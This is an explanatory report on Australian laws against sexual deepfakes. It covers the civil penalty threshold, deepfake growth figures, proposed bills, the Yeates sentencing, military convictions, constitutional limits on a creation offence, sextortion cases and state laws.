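The Attorney-General's Department copied the threshold from the 2018 offence. Parker Reeve, a department official, justified it to the committee by saying that a person who met it had shown a continuing pattern of behaviour for which a court had already penalised them.

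Inman Grant supported the provision but expected it to apply rarely, because her office usually resolves matters informally. She added that, to her knowledge, the office had never dealt with anyone who offended more than three times. That is hard to reconcile with the case of Rotondo, whom she was already suing over a long series of posts, including several he made after receiving the removal notice.

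His case also suggests that the threshold may be easier to reach than the critics feared. The court could have made a single order for all 12 posts, but Justice Longbottom imposed a separate penalty for each. If each penalty counts as an order, Rotondo passed the threshold in one day. This would weaken the case for lowering the threshold to one, but also undermine Reeve's justification, since a person could receive three orders without having ignored an earlier penalty. A court might instead treat the whole judgment as one order.

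The heavier offence probably could not have applied to anyone in its first year, since Rotondo's was the first civil penalty case under the Online Safety Act. The government promised to review the threshold after two years of operation, consulting eSafety and the communications department. The two years ended on 3 September 2026, so the review is now due. It should at least settle how to count several penalties imposed in one case.

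### How fast are deepfakes increasing?

Inman Grant told the inquiry that explicit deepfakes had increased "as much as 550 per cent year on year since 2019", and the Senate committee repeated the figure in its report. Her office's written submission describes a much smaller rise, citing a 2023 report by the website Home Security Heroes for a total increase of 550 per cent in deepfake videos over the four years from 2019 to 2023.

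The written figure, a rise of 550 per cent from 2019 to 2023, would turn 100 videos into 650, which is growth of about 60 per cent a year. If the number had risen by 550 per cent every year, it would have multiplied by 6.5 four times, and the 100 videos would have become nearly 180,000. The words "year on year" appear to be a mistake.

The spoken version also refers to explicit deepfakes, while the written one covers all deepfake videos. This difference matters much less because nearly all deepfake videos are pornographic.

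The committee's report also quotes a claim that deepfakes double every six months. At that rate, the number would grow 256-fold in four years, which is equally inconsistent with the written figure of a 550 per cent total rise. A rise of that size means the number doubled roughly every 18 months.

A survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, which eSafety cites in its submission, is a better guide to the number of victims than these figures, which do not count them. Among the Australian respondents, 3.7 per cent reported having been a victim of deepfake pornography in some form since turning 18, and 1.9 per cent said that someone had posted or sent such material of them.

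### Nudify services and the My Face, My Rights Bill

Removal notices deal with images one at a time, while "nudify" services let anyone make more in seconds. In 2024 Inman Grant asked for stronger powers against the services. iTnews' *eSafety makes pitch for more "technical regulation powers"* reports that she told the inquiry she would welcome the power to "de-platform" certain apps.

The Commissioner's main existing measure was an industry standard due to take effect in December 2024. It requires high-risk AI services to have safeguards and reporting tools, and sets rules for websites that distribute AI models. But its purpose is to prevent child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. eSafety acknowledged in its submission that the separate codes for pornography were meant to stop children from seeing it, not to protect the adults it depicts. A service that reliably refused pictures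 of children might therefore satisfy much of this regime while still generating fake nude images of women.

The problem was also growing among children. China Daily (2025) reported in June that eSafety had received twice as many complaints about altered intimate images of under-18s in 18 months as in the previous seven years. The monthly rate was more than nine times as high, although some of the increase may reflect greater awareness of where to complain.

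In July 2025 Kate Chaney, the independent MP, introduced a bill to criminalise the use of AI tools designed to create child sexual abuse material. Four months later she said the government had taken "no action on it", according to her *Victims of AI deepfakes could sue for emotional damages under new bill* (2025).

Senator David Pocock introduced a broader proposal, the My Face, My Rights Bill, on 24 November 2025. It would cover realistic fakes of a person's face or voice even if they were not sexual, such as those used in scams or political advertising. A victim would first complain to the platform or the person responsible. If the material was still online after 48 hours, the Commissioner could order its removal within another 24. Individuals who broke the rules would face civil penalties of up to $165,000, and companies up to $825,000.

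The bill's new removal scheme would exclude intimate images, because the Online Safety Act already covers them. Its more significant change would let victims of deepfakes sue for damages, including for emotional distress, without proving financial loss. In the Rotondo case, the Commissioner decided whether to sue, and the court awarded the money to the Commonwealth. The bill was still before the Senate on 4 December 2025.

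## Who has been prosecuted, and what conduct does the Act not reach?

The best-known person prosecuted under the Act is William Yeates, an Adelaide law student who made sexual deepfakes of a teenage girl and posted them online. In October 2026 a judge gave him a suspended prison sentence. Military tribunals had already convicted two members of the Australian Defence Force under the Act for sending genuine images. The Act does not apply to someone who makes a sexual deepfake but never sends it, or who only threatens to send one.

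### The charges against William Yeates

Yeates was 18 when he took photographs from the victim's social media accounts and used AI to turn them into sexual images and videos. He posted them on X and another website with highly offensive captions, according to The Queenslander's *'Degrading': deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026).

He originally faced 20 charges. *Deepfake and coercive control criminal charges now in court* (Stack, 2026) lists eight counts of creating or altering sexual material without consent, under the 2024 Act, and 12 of using a carriage service in a harassing or offensive way, under the older section 474.17. *First Deepfake Guilty Plea Puts Australia's AI Laws To The Test* (Shivaraman) also gives a total of 20, but *Private school graduate admits deepfake offence* (Hannant) gives 24.

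In April 2026 Yeates pleaded guilty in the Adelaide Magistrates Court to two charges under the Act and two of harassment. The CDPP withdrew the remaining charges after negotiations. Hannant dates the offences under the Act to 28 October 2024 and 8 February 2025, and the harassment offences to 19 September 2024 and Christmas Day 2025. The last date should almost certainly be Christmas Day 2024, because his list is otherwise in date order and Shivaraman places all the conduct between September 2024 and February 2025.

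Reports of the sentence include a fifth offence, making personal data available, which does not appear in reports from April or September. Parliament created that offence in separate privacy legislation in December 2024 against "doxxing", the malicious publication of someone's personal details.

| Offence | Counts | Part of the 2024 Act? | Maximum for each count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transmitting sexual material that the sender created or altered | 2 | Yes | 7 years |
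| Using a carriage service to menace, harass or cause offence | 2 | No | 5 years |
| Using a carriage service to make personal data available | 1 | No | 6 years |

The usual name for the first offence, "creating or altering sexual material without consent", is misleading because creating the material only increases the penalty for someone who also sends it. If Yeates had kept the deepfakes on his laptop, he would not have committed either of the Act's two offences.

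### Why Yeates avoided jail

At a hearing on 22 September 2026, the prosecutor asked for a sentence that included "some actual custody" and argued that the court should give great weight to deterring others. The prosecutor also argued that the victim had good reason to fear the material would follow her through adult life, because it could stay online forever. The Queenslander's *'I will heal': deepfake porn survivor's courageous vow* (2026) reports that the victim, by then 19, told Yeates the images were fake but their impact was "painfully real".

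Yeates read an apology in court. His barrister, Jane Powell, pointed to his age, his remorse and his early guilty plea. She also relied on three diagnoses he had received since his arrest: autism, an adjustment disorder and compulsive sexual behaviour disorder. She said he had come across misogynistic material online at 15 or 16.

On 27 October Judge Anne Barnett of the South Australian District Court sentenced him to two years and three months in prison. She suspended the whole term on condition that he enter a three-year good behaviour bond of $500. If he breaks the conditions, a court can send him to prison.

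Barnett accepted much of the prosecution's argument. She called the offending particularly serious because the material could reach a very large audience and remain accessible indefinitely. She said that AI tools had increased people's capacity to cause substantial harm, and that this kind of offending disproportionately targets women and girls. The victim needed continuing psychological support and still feared the material would resurface.

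In Yeates's favour, the judge took into account his youth, his diagnoses, his guilty plea and remorse, his treatment and his lack of earlier offences. She thought his prospects of rehabilitation were good and his risk of reoffending was low. He had become obsessed with the victim and irrationally believed that they were in a relationship.

According to the headline of IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026), the judge found "no malicious motive". That is hard to reconcile with her remark, quoted in Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026), that Yeates used online platforms "to humiliate, degrade and harass the victim". She may have meant that he acted out of obsession rather than spite, but even that reading is generous given his captions.

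The sentence covers all five offences and is just under a third of the maximum for one of the two counts under the Act. Nearly all of the judge's reasons for suspending it concern Yeates himself, so they would be of little help to an older offender or one who fought the charges and showed no remorse. The prosecutor's point about deterrence was serious because this was the first widely reported case, but a first offender who was 18 at the time and is responding to treatment is a strong candidate for a suspended sentence. By early December 2026 there was no news of an appeal.

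Barnett also ordered Yeates to forfeit his phone and laptop and to pay the victim's medical expenses, so she will receive something, unlike the women in the civil case against Rotondo. To get further compensation, she would probably have to sue at her own expense. Shivaraman notes that a new right to sue for invasion of privacy took effect in 2025, but that courts have hardly tested it on deepfakes.

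### Two earlier convictions in the military

Defence Force magistrates, who can try service members for civilian offences, convicted two men under section 474.17A in November 2025, five months before Yeates pleaded guilty. News reports nevertheless describe Yeates as the first person prosecuted, or the first convicted, under the new laws, and he may well be the first for a deepfake.

The first was a soldier whose partner, also in the Defence Force, had let him film them having sex. He sent three clips to another woman on Snapchat, and she told the partner. He pleaded guilty on 17 November. The magistrate reduced him to the rank of private and dismissed him from the Defence Force, according to the Office of the Judge Advocate General's *Case Summary* (2025).

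The soldier was convicted even though the partner's face did not appear in the clips. He was charged with the basic offence, although he had recorded the clips himself. Under the Act's wording, he seems to have been "responsible for the creation" of the material and could have faced the seven-year offence. The military prosecutor may have seen no reason to use a provision that the government had justified by referring to people who make deepfakes.

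The second man, a sailor, was travelling by bus to an exercise in November 2024 when a colleague lent him her phone for maps and music. He opened a hidden folder, found intimate images of her and sent them to his own phone. His former partner found them there and told the colleague. The sailor then reported himself to the military police.

The prosecutor in his case argued that only imprisonment was appropriate because the breach of trust was so serious. The defence pointed to his cooperation and the lack of evidence that he had shown the images more widely. The Office of the Judge Advocate General's *Case Summary* (2025) for the case records that on 25 November the magistrate imposed 60 days' detention and suspended 30 of them. The sailor therefore lost his liberty for a month over images he had apparently sent to nobody else, while Yeates kept his liberty despite publishing his images to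 the public. The comparison is imperfect because a military tribunal also has to maintain discipline, and military detention is a different punishment from prison.

Both cases involved people misusing genuine images without AI, an older problem that the government also wanted the new consent test to cover. The test probably simplified the sailor's prosecution, because the 2018 law would have required the prosecutor to show that secretly copying the pictures was a menacing, harassing or offensive use of a carriage service.

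### The Canberra public servant

In 2025 reports emerged that a public servant in Canberra had made more than 100 deepfake images of at least 16 colleagues. The authorities reportedly could not bring charges because they could not prove that the public servant had shared any of the images.

People who want a creation offence argue that the harm begins when someone makes the image. A woman who learns that a colleague has made sexual pictures of her has to decide whether she can keep working beside him, and she cannot know how many copies exist or who will see them. A law that applies only after he shares them can punish him, but it comes too late to prevent the worst of the damage.

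The main argument against criminalising creation alone is that an image nobody else sees does not damage anyone's reputation. It is closer to a private drawing or a fantasy, which the law leaves alone, and police could enforce a ban only by searching people's personal devices. This argument is reasonable for a crude sketch but much weaker for a realistic fake, because the maker may lose control of the file or decide to share it, and anyone who obtains it can pass it off as genuine. A creation offence could also carry a lower penalty than sharing, to reflect the difference in harm.

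The existing offence may cover more conduct than the Canberra case suggests. The sailor was convicted after admitting that he transmitted the images, although he sent them only to himself. If sending images to oneself counts as transmitting them, someone who emails a deepfake from a work computer to a personal account also commits an offence, and prosecutors do not need to find anyone else who viewed it.

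But he pleaded guilty, so nobody argued the point, and a civilian court would not have to follow the result. A defence lawyer could also point to the Criminal Code's main online offence for child abuse material, which separately lists accessing material, causing it to be transmitted to oneself, and transmitting it. Section 474.17A includes only transmitting, which suggests Parliament did not intend it to cover people who merely obtain material for themselves.

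### Could the Commonwealth ban the making of deepfakes?

The government left out a creation offence because ministers regarded the mere making of an image as constitutionally a matter for the states and territories. This constitutional limit applies when someone makes an image on a computer that is not connected to the internet, but few people work that way.

Most people who make sexual deepfakes use a website or an app. They send the photograph over the internet to a company's server, which sends back the fake, so they use a carriage service twice. Parliament could make it an offence to use a carriage service to create sexual material of someone without their consent. Such an offence would be harder to apply to someone who runs an AI model at home, although that person would usually have downloaded the model, and perhaps the victim's photograph, from the internet.

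Jonathan Clough, the law professor who criticised the drafting of the Act, suggested two other solutions. The first was an offence of using a carriage service to access the material. The Code already takes this approach to child abuse material, so the constitutional basis is familiar. But while possessing or viewing child abuse material is almost always wrong, a person who watches legal pornography may be unable to tell that a performer's face is fake or that she never agreed to publication. An accessing offence that used the Act's extended test of recklessness could therefore criminalise any viewer who gave no thought to consent. An offence limited to people who use an online service to make the material would avoid this problem.

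Clough's second suggestion was the external affairs power, which lets the Commonwealth pass laws to carry out Australia's treaty obligations. This power could support a ban on making deepfakes even when no internet connection is involved. One treaty that might suit is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which gives people a right to legal protection against unlawful interference with their privacy and attacks on their reputation. Parliament relied on the covenant's privacy provision in 1994 to protect consenting adults from prosecution for their private sexual conduct. Using it to support a creation offence would be less direct, because the covenant does not mention fake images, but the argument is reasonable.

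The constitutional limit also does not easily explain the Canberra case. Canberra is in the Australian Capital Territory, and section 122 of the Constitution lets the federal Parliament make laws for territories on any subject. Parliament could therefore have made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes there without mentioning carriage services. It had a political reason not to, because the territory has had its own elected assembly since 1989 and usually makes its own criminal law.

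A federal creation offence would therefore need careful drafting, but the constitutional objection does not show that it was impossible. The states could also remove the doubt by referring the necessary power to the Commonwealth, as they did for terrorism offences in the early 2000s.

### Threats and sexual extortion

Threatening to publish a sexual deepfake without sending it to anyone is not an offence under the 2024 Act. Such threats are common, as eSafety's complaint figures show.

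The omission matters less than the absence of a creation offence because other laws cover threats. A man who messages a woman to say he will post a fake of her is using a carriage service to menace her, which carries up to five years in prison under section 474.17. State laws can also apply. In South Australia, threatening to distribute an intimate image of an adult carries up to one year in prison or a $5,000 fine, according to Law Handbook SA. The maximum rises to two years or $10,000 if the person depicted is under 17. The federal offence can bring a much heavier sentence there, even though it was not written specifically for intimate images.

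In a case of sexual extortion, or "sextortion", Benjamin Jomaa, from New South Wales, sent AI-altered sexual images to women on Facebook and demanded real explicit photographs in return. A Gosford magistrate read out near-identical messages that Jomaa had sent to eight women and jailed him for more than two years, according to Farid's *'Sinister, threatening, vulgar': jail for sextortion*.

As worded, the 2024 Act could cover part of the conduct in a deepfake extortion case. A person who sends a woman a sexual deepfake of herself without her consent has transmitted it, even if she is the only recipient. But a charge under the Act would not address the demand, which is the main wrong, so prosecutors would generally want to charge another offence as well.

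Jomaa later won an appeal against his jail term. The appeal judge replaced it with a 27-month order to be served in the community, finding that his mental health conditions, including depression and autism, were better treated there. AAP's *Abhorrent AI sextortionist wins bid to leave prison* reports that the order bans him from using social media or encrypted messaging and from altering images with generative AI. These restrictions address the way he offended more directly than a short prison term would have.

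### State laws against creation

Creating a sexual deepfake is a crime in some states, so the maker's liability can depend on where they live. Victoria criminalised it before the federal Act, by making it an offence to produce an intimate image, including a digitally made one, without consent.

Nedim's *The offence of producing or distributing deepfake porn without consent in NSW* describes a bill on sexual deepfakes that Felicity Wilson, the New South Wales opposition's spokeswoman on women, introduced after the federal Act passed. In February 2026, the state expanded its offences to cover making a sexual deepfake without consent, whether or not the maker shares it, with a maximum penalty of three years in prison. The federal law covers only distribution, which Mondaq's *AI sexual deepfake images and audio laws offences and penalties* identifies as a limitation. According to Stack, the state's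 expanded offences also cover audio altered with AI, while it is uncertain whether the federal Act does.

South Australia's law covers both creating and distributing deepfakes that are humiliating, degrading or invasive. It covers a wider range of material than the federal law because the images need not be sexual. The state's Labor government developed the law with Connie Bonaros, a member of the state's upper house, according to the Premier of South Australia's *Nation leading changes tackling the dark side of artificial intelligence*.

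Sources differ on the date of South Australia's offence. Stevens, in *Artificially generated content*, says the state passed the bill in October 2024, whereas Hannant says it introduced its laws in late 2025. The bill's title includes 2024, but a bill often keeps the year of its introduction even if it becomes law later. If Hannant is right, the state offence came after Yeates's last offence in February 2025, so prosecutors could not have charged him under it for making the deepfakes.
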